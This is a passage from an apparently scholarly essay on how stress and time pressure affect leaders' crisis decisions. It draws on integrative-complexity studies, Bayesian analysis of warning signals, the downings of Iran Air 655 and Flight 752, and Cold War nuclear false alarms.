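In a 1993 essay that Boin reprinted, Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin examined a wider range of crises and found that time pressure often moves decisions down to the people on the spot. Dutch police commanders facing riots in the early 1980s were supposed to request reinforcements through the mayor, the provincial governor and the Home Office. This took too long, so they called one another directly and got permission afterwards. After an explosion crippled the Apollo 13 spacecraft in 1970, flight managers on the ground still hoped for a moon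 landing. The astronauts had felt the jolt and took the damage more seriously, and the managers gradually gave them a larger role in decisions.

Delegation makes sense when a leader has almost no time to decide. 't Hart and colleagues reported that American presidents since Eisenhower had authorized some military commanders to launch a nuclear counterattack if a strike disabled Washington. This decentralized the decision in advance, in case nobody had time to reach the president during a crisis.

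Leaders may also take control for reasons that have little to do with their own stress. In 1985, 39 people died after fighting in the crowd at the Heysel football stadium in Brussels. The Belgian interior minister stayed at his apartment and let officials at the stadium decide whether the match should go ahead, because they could judge the situation better. He promised to take responsibility for their decision, but the press and parliament attacked him as indifferent. A minister who remembers that criticism might take charge in the next crisis even if he is calm.

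### Bureaucratic habits and ready-made plans

George thought that stress could also make an organization less rigid. In ordinary times, information has to pass up through layers of officials who follow standard procedures and guard their departments' interests. A serious threat gives them a reason to search more widely and to put procedures and rivalries aside.

't Hart and colleagues thought that rivalries between organizations often get worse in a crisis. An emergency service or special police unit may have to prove that it deserves to exist, and its chiefs know that budgets will be discussed afterwards. The American armed services, for example, competed destructively with one another when planning the failed 1980 mission to rescue hostages from Iran.

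The benefit George described also depends on time. If the deadline is too short, officials can't widen their search, and too many messages may overwhelm them. They then tend to apply a ready-made plan unchanged, even if the situation differs in important ways from the one the planners imagined, as the Russian and German generals did with their mobilization plans in 1914. George expected this to happen more often when crises are frequent. Secrecy adds to the danger because it keeps outsiders from examining a department's favorite plan before the leader has to approve it.

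A leader who wants to change an organization's usual plan may have to interfere in its details. During the blockade of Cuba in 1962, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, clashed bitterly with navy commanders over where the ships should be and what tactics they should use. According to the threat-rigidity thesis, organizations under threat both tighten control and rely on practiced responses, but McNamara tightened control to keep the navy from running the blockade its usual way.

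## Do leaders in real crises decide worse?

Richard Nixon wrote in 1962, before he became president, that a leader discovers "all the latent strengths he never knew he had" only in a crisis. Renshon and Renshon (2008), in *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making*, group the political scientist Daryl Press with Nixon. Press argued that people rely on quick mental shortcuts in everyday matters but think much more carefully when a military crisis raises the stakes. George and Holsti thought stress was more likely to do harm, and there are examples of real leaders to support both views.

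### Leaders who broke down

George listed several leaders who could not cope. Stalin seems to have suffered a temporary depression after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, came close to physical and emotional collapse in 1956, when his invasion of Egypt to retake the Suez Canal failed. Jawaharlal Nehru of India and Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt became mentally and physically unable to function after their countries' military setbacks in 1962 and 1967. Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's army chief of staff, was visibly overstressed, or possibly had nicotine poisoning, and had to give up his duties for a time in the weeks before the war of June 1967.

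Four of these five men broke down after a disaster, so their breakdowns can't explain the decisions that led to it. Eden, for example, had already ordered the invasion when he broke down. These cases show that defeat can incapacitate a leader who still has decisions to make, but they are poor evidence that deadlines impair a leader's judgment before a defeat. Rabin collapsed before the war, but the cause is uncertain.

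In 1984 a former high official told George that two important members of Kennedy's advisory group had become passive and unable to do their work during the Cuban missile crisis. He did not name them. Their colleagues noticed and took over their duties, and most accounts still rate the group's performance highly. Theodore Sorensen, who took part in the group's meetings, wrote afterwards that fatigue could "numb the good sense as well as the senses" of articulate men.

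Colleagues can step in when a leader visibly collapses. George worried more about milder damage that nobody notices. A list of collapses can't show how common that damage is, so researchers needed a way to measure the thinking of leaders who were still at work.

### Scoring how a leader argues

The Canadian psychologist Peter Suedfeld has spent decades working on one such measure, integrative complexity, the kind of text score that Sawatzky used to rework Janis and Mann's model. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) describes a scale from 1 to 7. One of its sample passages with a score of 1 evidently comes from the missile crisis. The speaker wants to send Khrushchev a message immediately, without talking to anybody, and to warn him about firing on American planes: "one shot and in we come".

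Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, reprints examples from the scoring manual, all on whether people should have to retire at 65. In shortened form, they run as follows:

| Score | What the scorer looks for | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One point of view, without qualification | Compulsory retirement is good for society. Anyone who thinks that old people still have much to contribute is wrong. |
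| 3 | At least two views that the writer accepts as legitimate | Some people want to make room for new ideas, and others value experience. Each group overlooks part of the other's case. |
| 5 | A connection between the views | The young have technical skills and the old know history. A country needs both to develop technology and plan its use, so it has to find work for both. |
| 7 | A general principle that explains how the parts affect one another | A society that prizes productivity comes to see old people as useless. They may then use their growing power against the young, which makes the community less civilized for everyone. |

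Scores of 2, 4 and 6 are for passages that only hint at the next level. The position a writer takes doesn't affect the score, so a person could defend compulsory retirement at level 7 or attack it at level 1.

To score a leader, researchers randomly pick at least five paragraphs from each period they want to compare. They remove names and dates as far as they can and shuffle the paragraphs, so that the scorers don't know which ones came from the eve of a war. This is an advantage over case studies written by people who know how the crisis ended. Scorers qualify by reaching a reliability of 0.85 with experts, and a second person rescores 10 to 20 percent of the material.

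### Crises that ended in war

In *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977) scored the complexity of diplomatic messages from five crises. Two led to war, in Europe in 1914 and in Korea in 1950. Three ended peacefully: the dispute between France and Germany over Morocco in 1911, the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Messages from the crises that ended in war were significantly less complex. As the climax approached, complexity fell in 1914 and rose in 1962.

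Those results fit Holsti's account of 1914 and come from a different method of analyzing the documents. But five crises are a small sample, regardless of how many messages each produced. If complexity were unrelated to war, the two war crises would still have the two lowest complexity scores one time in ten.

Other wars show a similar pattern. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez (1977), in *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity*, scored United Nations speeches about the Middle East from twenty different years for complexity. Israeli and Arab speeches became markedly simpler in the months before the region's major wars. In the American Civil War, the Confederate general Robert E. Lee's scores fell from 4.60 at the battle of Antietam in 1862 to 1.50 at Spotsylvania in 1864, as his army ran short of men and supplies. They rose past their earlier high as soon as he had decided to surrender.

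A larger comparison gives weaker support. *War Motives*, a set of slides on the psychology of going to war, reports results for nine pairs of crises. One crisis in each pair led to war and the other ended peacefully. Leaders' statements were more complex in the peaceful crises, but chance would produce a difference that large about 7 or 8 times in 100. Leaders' apparent motives separated war from peace more reliably. References to power were much more common in the war crises, and references to friendly relations were much more common in the peaceful ones. Chance would produce differences that large less than once in a thousand times.

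Suedfeld explains the changes with his cognitive manager model. Complex thinking takes time, energy and attention, so sensible people use only as much of it as a problem deserves. When a hard problem appears, their thinking becomes more complex. If the problem goes on and gets worse, they exhaust themselves and look for a simple way out, which in an international crisis may mean attacking. The model is another version of the upside-down U and has the same weakness, since a fall in complexity can mean either exhaustion or a sensible saving of effort.

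Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld (1995) tested the theory on Kennedy's inner circle in *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis*. Complexity rose as the group grasped the problem and weighed solutions, then fell as options narrowed and no settlement appeared. This complicates the earlier finding that complexity increased in 1962. The supposed hawks and doves did not differ in complexity, in public or in private.

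Kennedy and his brother Robert did not show the later fall. Suedfeld and his co-authors point out that, unlike most of the group, the brothers knew about the secret deal over the American missiles in Turkey. The others may therefore have sounded simpler because they saw fewer ways out, rather than because they were more tired. But Robert Kennedy made the promise only on the evening of 27 October, so the deal can't explain why the brothers showed no fall before then, and they may just have coped better than the others.

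### Exhaustion or bargaining?

Leaders sometimes speak simply on purpose. Tetlock argued that a blunt statement can signal firmness to an opponent, while a balanced one can create a false impression of reasonableness. If a leader is being blunt for this reason, a low score would reflect tactics rather than stress.

If leaders simplify what they say for effect, they would be expected to do so mainly in public. Guttieri and colleagues found that Kennedy's advisers were significantly more complex in private, but only two of five studies comparing private and public statements found this difference. Walker and Watson (1994), in *Integrative Complexity and British Decisions during the Munich and Polish Crises*, saw signs of both explanations in 1938 and 1939. They linked low complexity toward other governments to a competitive strategy, and low complexity within the British government to high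 stress.

Bargaining can't be the only reason people write more simply under stress. Suedfeld and colleagues cite experiments in which students did so when exposed to noise or when an exam was near, though they had no opponent to impress. In periods of acute social stress, novelists, scientists and presidents of the American Psychological Association also wrote less complex texts about subjects unrelated to the crisis.

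Surprise attacks are harder to interpret. Suedfeld and Bluck (1988), in *Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks*, found that the attacking government's statements became simpler before the attack, while the victim's did not. Deliberate deception seems unlikely, because a government trying to lull its victim should have kept sounding balanced. But an attacker chooses the date, and is under less time pressure than most governments in a crisis. Its leaders may have sounded simpler because they had made up their minds and no longer needed to weigh the alternatives, in which case the decision caused the drop in complexity rather than resulting from it.

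Statements made in a hurry also score lower than prepared ones, and speech scores lower than writing. A foreign minister who dictates a reply in ten minutes will probably get a lower score than one who works on it overnight. Some of the fall in scores during crises could reflect how quickly people had to produce the texts, even if they had thought carefully about the decision.

### A century of crises

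Computer scoring has allowed a much larger test. Morrison (2023), in *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, used a program called AutoIC to score 1.3 million paragraphs by 95 American, British and Soviet or Russian leaders. The texts covered 142 international crises between 1918 and 2019. The median score during a crisis was 1.93. The lowest, 1.29, was for the United States in 1964 after the naval clashes with North Vietnam in the Gulf of Tonkin. The highest, 2.58, was for Britain in 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland.

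Complexity was already low in the two months before a crisis began. If Morrison's model is a standard logistic regression, a complexity score 0.2 points lower was associated with about 24 percent higher odds of a crisis in the next two months. In an earlier study of the two major Berlin crises, American and Soviet leaders' thinking also became simpler beforehand and more complex as each crisis went on. The stress of a crisis can't explain simple thinking that came before it, although rising tension might.

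After Morrison allowed for each leader's usual level, leaders scored 0.11 points *higher* in crises that threatened a country's existence or could have gravely damaged it. Of Morrison's results, this is the hardest to reconcile with the impairment view, because leaders should have felt the most stress in these crises. Scores were 0.07 points lower in crises with a violent trigger. Both effects are small, less than a tenth of the distance between the lowest and highest crisis scores. The pattern is closer to what Press expected, with leaders taking more care when the stakes are highest, but a sudden attack seems to have the opposite effect.

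Leaders with lower scores also responded more forcefully, but this relationship disappeared once Morrison accounted for how grave the threat was and whether the crisis had begun with violence. Leaders may simply talk bluntly and use force when attacked. In a 2024 dissertation, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence*, Morrison later found that lower complexity was associated with more reliance on violence, more hostility and more deaths, even with several other factors held constant. Complexity had no significant relationship with how successfully a crisis ended for the leader's country.

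A program may not measure exactly the same thing as a trained reader. In 2010 Suedfeld compared human scores with those of an older program, Profiler Plus, which counts words such as "possibly" and "certainly". The two agreed only weakly, and not at all on highly complex passages. Human scores for Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, followed changes in tension around the 2008 war with Russia, but the program's scores did not. AutoIC is a different system, so these results don't refute Morrison, but they are a reason to be cautious about differences of a tenth of a point.

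Even perfectly accurate complexity scores would not show whether leaders decided well. Neville Chamberlain's thinking at the 1938 Munich conference was comparatively complex, but Hitler outmaneuvered him. Winston Churchill's view of Nazi Germany was simple and correct. Suedfeld and his co-authors insist that complexity is unrelated to whether a decision is moral or right, and they reject the common assumption that going to war proves leaders decided badly. The research gives fairly good evidence that leaders' language often becomes simpler before a war. Showing that their judgment also gets worse would require examining the decisions themselves.

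### Case studies of leaders who coped

Researchers in Michael Brecher's project on international crises reconstructed how governments looked for information, whom leaders consulted and which alternatives they considered as a crisis grew and faded. Brecher and Benjamin Geist studied Israel in 1967 and 1973. Avi Shlaim wrote about the United States during the Berlin blockade, Alan Dowty about American decisions in three Middle East crises, and Karen Dawisha about the Soviet leaders who invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968.

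George, who had argued that stress does harm, accepted that these books were evidence against his view. In his reading, they showed that the quality of decision making often improved in important respects or stayed at a high or acceptable level. But Janice Stein and Raymond Tanter, who examined Israel's decisions before the 1967 war in detail, judged their quality to be mixed. Rabin had to step aside during that crisis, so a government can apparently decide tolerably well without the head of its army.

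Brecher also tested 23 hypotheses about behavior under stress against Israel's record in 1967 and 1973, and the evidence supported more than two-thirds of them. That total alone can't show whether stress impairs judgment, because it includes hypotheses that leaders under stress decide better in some ways, such as searching harder for information, as well as hypotheses that they decide worse in others, such as seeing fewer options.

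Most of these governments also had plenty of time, as Brecher's definition of a crisis allows. The Berlin blockade, for example, lasted almost a year. The books are good evidence that stress and danger don't by themselves ruin a government's decisions, but they are much weaker evidence about leaders who have only an hour to decide.

### Do careful procedures lead to better outcomes?

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) asked instead whether careless decision making in a crisis has bad results. In *Decision Making during International Crises*, they examined how American presidents had handled 19 crises since the Second World War. They checked each case for seven symptoms of defective decision making, which correspond to Janis and Mann's seven criteria for vigilance. The more symptoms they found, the worse the outcome tended to be.

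All 19 cases were crises, yet the quality of the decision-making process varied a good deal. Stress alone therefore can't determine how carefully leaders decide, even if it makes carelessness more likely. The study could not show how much more likely, because it included no decisions made in calm conditions.

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, tested Herek, Janis and Huth's study of 19 crises against the best documented of them, the Cuban missile crisis. New evidence had made the sources behind the study's rating of that crisis look incomplete. Welch doubted both the study's conclusions and its criteria. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

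One mistaken rating out of 19 might not change the overall result, but if historians misjudged the crisis they knew best, the other 18 ratings may be even less accurate. Hindsight could also have biased the ratings, as with Janis's groupthink cases, because historians probably look harder for neglected warnings after a disaster than after a success. This could explain some of the link between bad process and bad outcomes.

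In *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow returned to the 19 crises to find out what came before the errors. The conditions they identified included the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership or of methodical procedures, closed-mindedness, and a group's inflated view of itself. Most of these conditions exist in an administration before any crisis begins.

In a second study, *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) examined 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. They coded the process from case studies and based the outcome scores on a survey of 21 foreign policy experts. Using separate judges reduces the risk that one person's opinion of a case will affect both scores, though hindsight could still affect them. The group's structure and how it handled information were both related to the outcome. Features of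 the situation made very little difference to either the outcome or how well the group handled information.

This is some of the best evidence against the idea that leaders inevitably make poor decisions in a crisis. It is weaker evidence about the effects of stress, because two presidents in the same situation can feel very different amounts of it.

### What the records leave out

Like Holsti's study of 1914, almost all of this research infers stress instead of measuring it. George mentioned possible signs, such as flustered or faster speech, bodily tension and irritability, but thought it would be very hard to find signs that held for people in general. Without a measure, both sides can be right about the same cases. For example, Brecher's leaders may have coped well because their stress was only moderate.

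Some of the effects on George's list also remain guesses. Renshon and Renshon thought the evidence for cognitive rigidity was good, but they knew of no data showing that stress makes leaders shift the burden to the opponent. In nearly all crises, adversaries have already given leaders grounds for suspicion, so leaders might blame them just as much if they were calm.

The leaders historians can study are not a fair sample, either. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister for 28 years, was the only leader in one study whose thinking became more complex in crises. Suedfeld and his co-authors suggest that the ability to keep thinking in complex ways under pressure may help statesmen keep their jobs. If people who cope badly tend to lose office, a researcher who studies long careers will mostly find people who cope well. Bureaucracies also tend to take decisions away from a sick official while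 leaving him in his post, so even when the record shows a sound decision, he may have had little to do with it.

Scoring texts also misses leaders who collapse, because they stop producing texts. After the German invasion on 22 June 1941, Stalin did not address the Soviet public until 3 July. Morrison found 175 crises involving the three powers but had enough text for only 142. Researchers also can't use this method on the decisions that leave the least time to think, because a president with five minutes to answer a missile warning might not utter five scorable paragraphs.

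## Why does too little time favor the worst-case reading?

Decisions made in a few minutes leave historians few texts to score. But many of these decisions start with an alarm, and we can calculate how much an alarm should change someone's mind.

Suppose an officer runs a small country's missile warning center. On a quiet night she thinks there is a 2 percent chance the neighboring country will attack before morning. Then her radar reports a missile. Assume the radar does this on 80 percent of nights with an attack and 4 percent of nights without one, so a report is 20 times as likely if there is an attack.

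In 1,000 such nights, she would expect 20 attacks and 16 true alarms. She would also expect 980 peaceful nights and about 39 false alarms. Only 16 of the 55 alarms are real, or 29 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the same answer:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of the evidence if there is an attack ÷ chance of it if there is none)

Her odds before the alarm were 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. Multiplying them by 20 gives 0.41, which is a probability of 0.41 ÷ 1.41, or 29 percent.

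Next she checks a satellite, which shows nothing. If that result is ten times as likely when there is no attack as when there is one, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of ten. A second check, on a separate sensor, cuts them by a factor of ten again. The table also shows the odds in a crisis, when she starts out believing the chance of an attack is 20 percent.

| What she knows | Quiet night | Crisis |
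| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the alarm | 2% | 20% |
| After the alarm | 29% | 83% |
| After one check finds nothing | 3.9% | 33% |
| After two checks find nothing | 0.4% | 4.8% |

The alarm is equally strong evidence in both columns. If she has to decide as soon as it goes off, she will think an attack unlikely on a quiet night and very likely in a crisis, because her earlier beliefs differ. With time for two checks, she would think an attack unlikely in either case.

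An emergency starts with an alarming signal, and most such signals are false, so most of the information that arrives later is reassuring. A short deadline forces leaders to decide before they receive it. If missiles really were coming, though, the satellite would probably detect them, and the later information would raise the odds of an attack. Hurried people may also give too much weight to negative information, as in Wright's experiment, which would make the bias toward the worst case stronger.

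The calculation assumes that the checks are independent. If the satellite and the radar send their data through the same faulty computer, the second check adds very little.

### When is it reasonable to act on the worst case?

The officer also has to consider what each mistake would cost. If the probability of an attack is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × the cost of a missed attack. Acting is better when:

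p > cost of acting on a false alarm ÷ (cost of acting on a false alarm + cost of missing a real attack)

Suppose a leader is deciding whether to send people to shelters. If a missed attack would be 99 times as bad as a wasted night underground, she should sound the sirens whenever the probability of an attack is above 1 percent. On a quiet night, the probability is still above 1 percent after one check has found nothing, so she should sound them.

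Shooting at the object is different, because it could be an airliner. If she considers the two mistakes equally bad, she needs the probability of an attack to be above 50 percent before she fires. In a crisis she would fire right after the alarm, when the probability is 83 percent, but not after one negative check had lowered it to 33 percent. Whether she shot down an airliner would then depend on whether she had time for the check.

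For a leader deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, launching on a false alarm could be far worse than waiting during a real attack, especially if some of her country's weapons would survive. If she thought it nine times as bad, she would need to be more than 90 percent sure the attack was real before launching, and the alarm alone would not make her that sure, even in the crisis.

A leader can usually wait for another check before acting. Waiting is worthwhile if the result could change her decision and the delay would do little harm. A short deadline makes waiting more harmful, so it can be reasonable to act on a worst case that is probably wrong. This is easiest to defend when the action has few downsides and she can undo it.

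### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had been sent there during the Iran-Iraq War, when American warships were protecting tankers in the Gulf. Its Aegis system, the navy's most advanced radar and missile system, recorded what its operators could see. Fogarty (1988) used the recordings to reconstruct the flight in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*.

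| Local time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 9:47 | The airliner takes off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also uses. The ship's radar detects it 47 miles away. |
| 9:49–9:50 | The crew starts to send radio warnings. Operators identify the plane as an F-14 fighter. |
| 9:51 | At 28 miles, Captain Will Rogers tells his superior that he will fire at 20 miles unless the plane turns away. |
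| 9:52 | The plane passes the 20-mile point, climbing through 10,000 feet. Rogers holds his fire. |
| 9:53 | At about 15 miles, another American ship sends the last warning. Rogers hears that the plane is descending and decides to fire. |
| 9:54:05 | Rogers turns the firing key. |
| 9:54:43 | Two missiles hit the plane at 13,500 feet, 8 miles from the ship. |

The ship fired a little over seven minutes after detecting the plane. Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, estimated that Rogers actually had less than a minute to decide. For most of the flight, Rogers was concentrating on a gun battle with Iranian speedboats. One of his guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to use the other that it tilted to one side.

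He had good reason to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one around the Fourth of July, and Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. He also had reason to fear waiting. In 1987 an Iraqi plane had attacked the American frigate *Stark* by mistake, and the navy had since told captains that they could fire without waiting to be shot at.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the decision in his endorsement of Fogarty's findings. The plane had come from a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship, and gave off no signals that clearly identified it, and nobody answered the warnings. Crowe wrote that proof of its innocence "never came".

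But an airliner could easily have done all of this. Airliners used Bandar Abbas too, and the *Vincennes* was only a mile from the centerline of their route, so a plane on that route would fly toward it. The pilots were busy talking to air traffic controllers and may not have heard the warnings. The evidence was about as likely to come from an airliner as from a fighter, so it should have barely changed the odds, and Rogers's judgment depended mostly on what he already expected.

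The plane's altitude was more informative, and Aegis correctly showed the plane climbing the whole time. Yet a petty officer kept reporting that it was descending and speeding up, and by the end he was yelling. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed these reports on without checking the console in front of him. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure of what is happening misperceives whatever doesn't fit. Three other crew members also thought the plane was descending, but they may have got the idea from one another.

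Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history for the US Navy, gives a more ordinary explanation. Rogers asked about the plane using an old tracking number, which the computer had reassigned to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. That jet was descending, and the answer he got described it instead of the plane he meant. The crew had also looked for the flight in the airline timetable and missed it, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the plane had left 27 minutes late. Hurried checks like these can make a threat seem more likely than it is.

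Crist thought the report that the plane was descending may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because a climbing plane at that range could still have attacked. If Crowe was right, glancing at the console to check the report would probably not have saved the airliner. Rogers would have had to identify the plane, which would have taken longer.

Aegis supplied accurate data, but the crew drew the wrong conclusion from it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, overstate what the system could do when they write that it correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the result. Crowe pointed out that the navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft.

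Commander David Carlson of the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, had also heard that the plane was an F-14. According to Cox, he had his missile radar pointed at it to provoke a reaction and got none. His own radar showed the plane climbing, and he detected no signals typical of an F-14, so he correctly decided that it was an airliner. He assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information and didn't pass on his assessment.

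The available minutes were enough for Carlson to judge correctly, but he was not in a gun battle, and the plane was not flying at his ship. Rogers had also created some of his own time pressure by pursuing the speedboats into Iranian waters, against standing orders, after they fired near his helicopter.

### Flight 752

Iran made a similar mistake on 8 January 2020. It had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq at about two that morning and expected the United States to hit back. At 6:12 a Ukrainian airliner took off from Tehran. A Revolutionary Guard air-defense unit shot it down less than three minutes later, killing all 176 people on board.

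Iranian investigators said that the unit's direction system was off by 105 degrees, so the plane seemed to come from the southwest, where an attack from Iraq might appear. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) gives the Iranian account second by second:

- **6:13:56.** The operator detects the plane and classifies it as a threat.
- **6:14:19.** He tries to report it to his coordination center, but the message does not get through.
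- **6:14:39.** He fires without permission.
- **6:15:09.** He fires a second missile.

An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide. By Iran's own timeline, the operator had 43 seconds between detecting the plane and firing, 20 of them after the failed call, and another half-minute before firing the second missile.

The failed call was the most important missed check, because the center had cleared the flight for takeoff four minutes earlier and might have recognized the error (Janes, 2020). An Iranian official suggested that the communications network may have been overloaded. If so, the crisis made an attack seem more likely and also blocked information that could have corrected the mistake. Iran's air-defense network had also reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night. The crew had reason to fear waiting, too, because an attacker usually tries to destroy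 units like theirs first.

Time pressure doesn't explain everything. The misalignment should not have made a climbing airliner look level or descending, although the Canadian analysts did not know how well the unit's display showed altitude. Nine other flights had left the airport that night, four of them after the unit had, according to Iran, moved and lost its alignment. The operator's commanders should therefore have had several chances to notice the problem. Senior officials had hours to close the airspace and decided to keep it open.

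This account relies heavily on Iran's own statements. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) called it plausible but said Iran had provided no evidence for it. The Canadian analysts found nothing to contradict the claim that the operator mistook the plane for a threat and fired without approval.

### How many minutes does a missile warning leave?

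Leaders have the least time under a policy of launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that this can leave them "mere minutes", whereas in other nuclear crises they may have days or weeks.

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) described how the American system would detect an attack. Satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines shortly after launch. Coastal radars would pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and northern radars would pick up land-based missiles several minutes after that.

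The system used two signals, heat and radar echoes, so that one could check the other. But the radar check came after the satellite alarm, and waiting for it used up some of the time for a decision.

Hart and Goldwater expected a land-based missile to take about 30 minutes to arrive. In the earlier example with that much warning, 13 minutes remained for both verification and judgment. American officers took five to eight minutes to resolve several of the false alarms described below. Checks of that length would leave the president five to eight minutes for judgment.

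### False alarms in the United States

American officers evaluated possible threats in three stages. Duty officers first compared their data in a missile display conference. If the threat still seemed possible, they called a threat assessment conference with more senior people. The third stage, a missile attack conference, would bring in the president, but nobody had called one by the autumn of 1980.

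From January 1979 to June 1980, there were 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America, along with thousands of routine ones. Only four led to a threat assessment. Anyone who did this work knew from experience that most signals were harmless. That experience gives the kind of low starting probability that protects the officer in the quiet-night column.

Sometimes the order of the signals was enough to raise doubts. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, described a seven-minute conference that June over a computer error at one radar. He thought an attack had been very unlikely from the beginning because the radar was one of the last in the warning sequence, and other sensors should have detected an attack first.

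A single radar prompted the October 1979 call that left Odom wondering what to do with four or five minutes. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the radar indicated "with high confidence" that a missile would land in the sea 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer considered a higher alert but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had actually picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Waiting for the predicted impact was an excellent way to test the warning, but a leader who means to launch before impact can't use it.

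The alarm of 9 November 1979 looked more convincing. According to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015), the test data on the live displays resembled an all-out attack on American command centers, bombers and missiles. The displays showed more than 200 missiles from submarines alone. But the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing.

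Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation of the November alarm. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed inconsistencies within a minute. Brown wrote that the officers rejected the warning in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off in the meantime. Brown told President Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown was closer to the events, but he had reason to reassure him.

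In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands. This was not unusual, but the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a memo published by the National Security Archive, a conference about the launch ended after five minutes, when officers learned that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

On 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force at any sign of attack, so he sent the crews to start their engines. NORAD constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and a failed chip had caused the false alarm by changing some of the zeros to twos.

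Officers soon saw that the sensors had detected nothing, that the numbers made no military sense, and that different command posts were getting different figures. Starting the engines was an easily reversed precaution, and the crews shut them down again. But precautions also continued after officers had reason to doubt the warnings. A command plane in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. When NORAD reproduced the fault three days later while looking for its cause, the bomber crews started their engines again.

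Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machines' errors. They also asked whether the officers could have recognized a real attack that came just after false data. Experience of false alarms makes officers less likely to overreact, but it could also make them dismiss a true warning. Brown had found the November incident largely reassuring, but after more alarms in 1980 he told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious", according to the National Security Archive.

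### 1983, 1995 and 2022

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Tension was high, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner that month, killing 269 people. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said he did not trust the new system and thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds.

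Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and other people might have stopped a launch if he had called the alarm real. Still, he called it false before he could prove it, and he said afterwards that he had been far from certain.

The Norwegian research rocket of January 1995 is weaker evidence about leaders under pressure. Norway had notified Russia beforehand, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. Yeltsin activated the briefcase for communicating with his nuclear commanders, but Podvig doubts that he came close to launching.

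On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. It flew for about seven minutes and crashed without killing anyone. The Pakistani air force had tracked it correctly, so the uncertainty was about India's intentions. Pakistan's leaders had almost no time to decide anything during the flight, but once the missile had landed and no others followed, they could wait for an explanation at little risk. India admitted the accident two days later and eventually dismissed three officers.

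### Why did nobody launch?

Independent sensors explain much of the restraint in the American cases. They provided quick evidence against an attack, and officers had time to look at it. Rogers also had correct data, but he and his advisers didn't use it. The Iranian operator could not reach the people who had cleared the flight.

The political situation also helped officers judge the American alarms correctly. None came at the height of a confrontation like the one over Cuba, when officers might have initially put the chance of an attack closer to 20 percent than 2. Tensions were higher in 1983, and Petrov's doubts probably mattered more. He doubted the alarm partly because he expected a real attack to be larger, and that reasoning could fail against an enemy who began with a small strike.

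Luck also played a part, at least in the timing. There were four threat assessment conferences in the 18 months from January 1979 to June 1980. If they occurred at random at that rate, a two-week crisis would have about a one in ten chance of including one. The rate was probably unusual, since equipment faults and tests contributed to it, but with conferences that frequent, a false alarm during a real crisis would not have been a remarkable coincidence.

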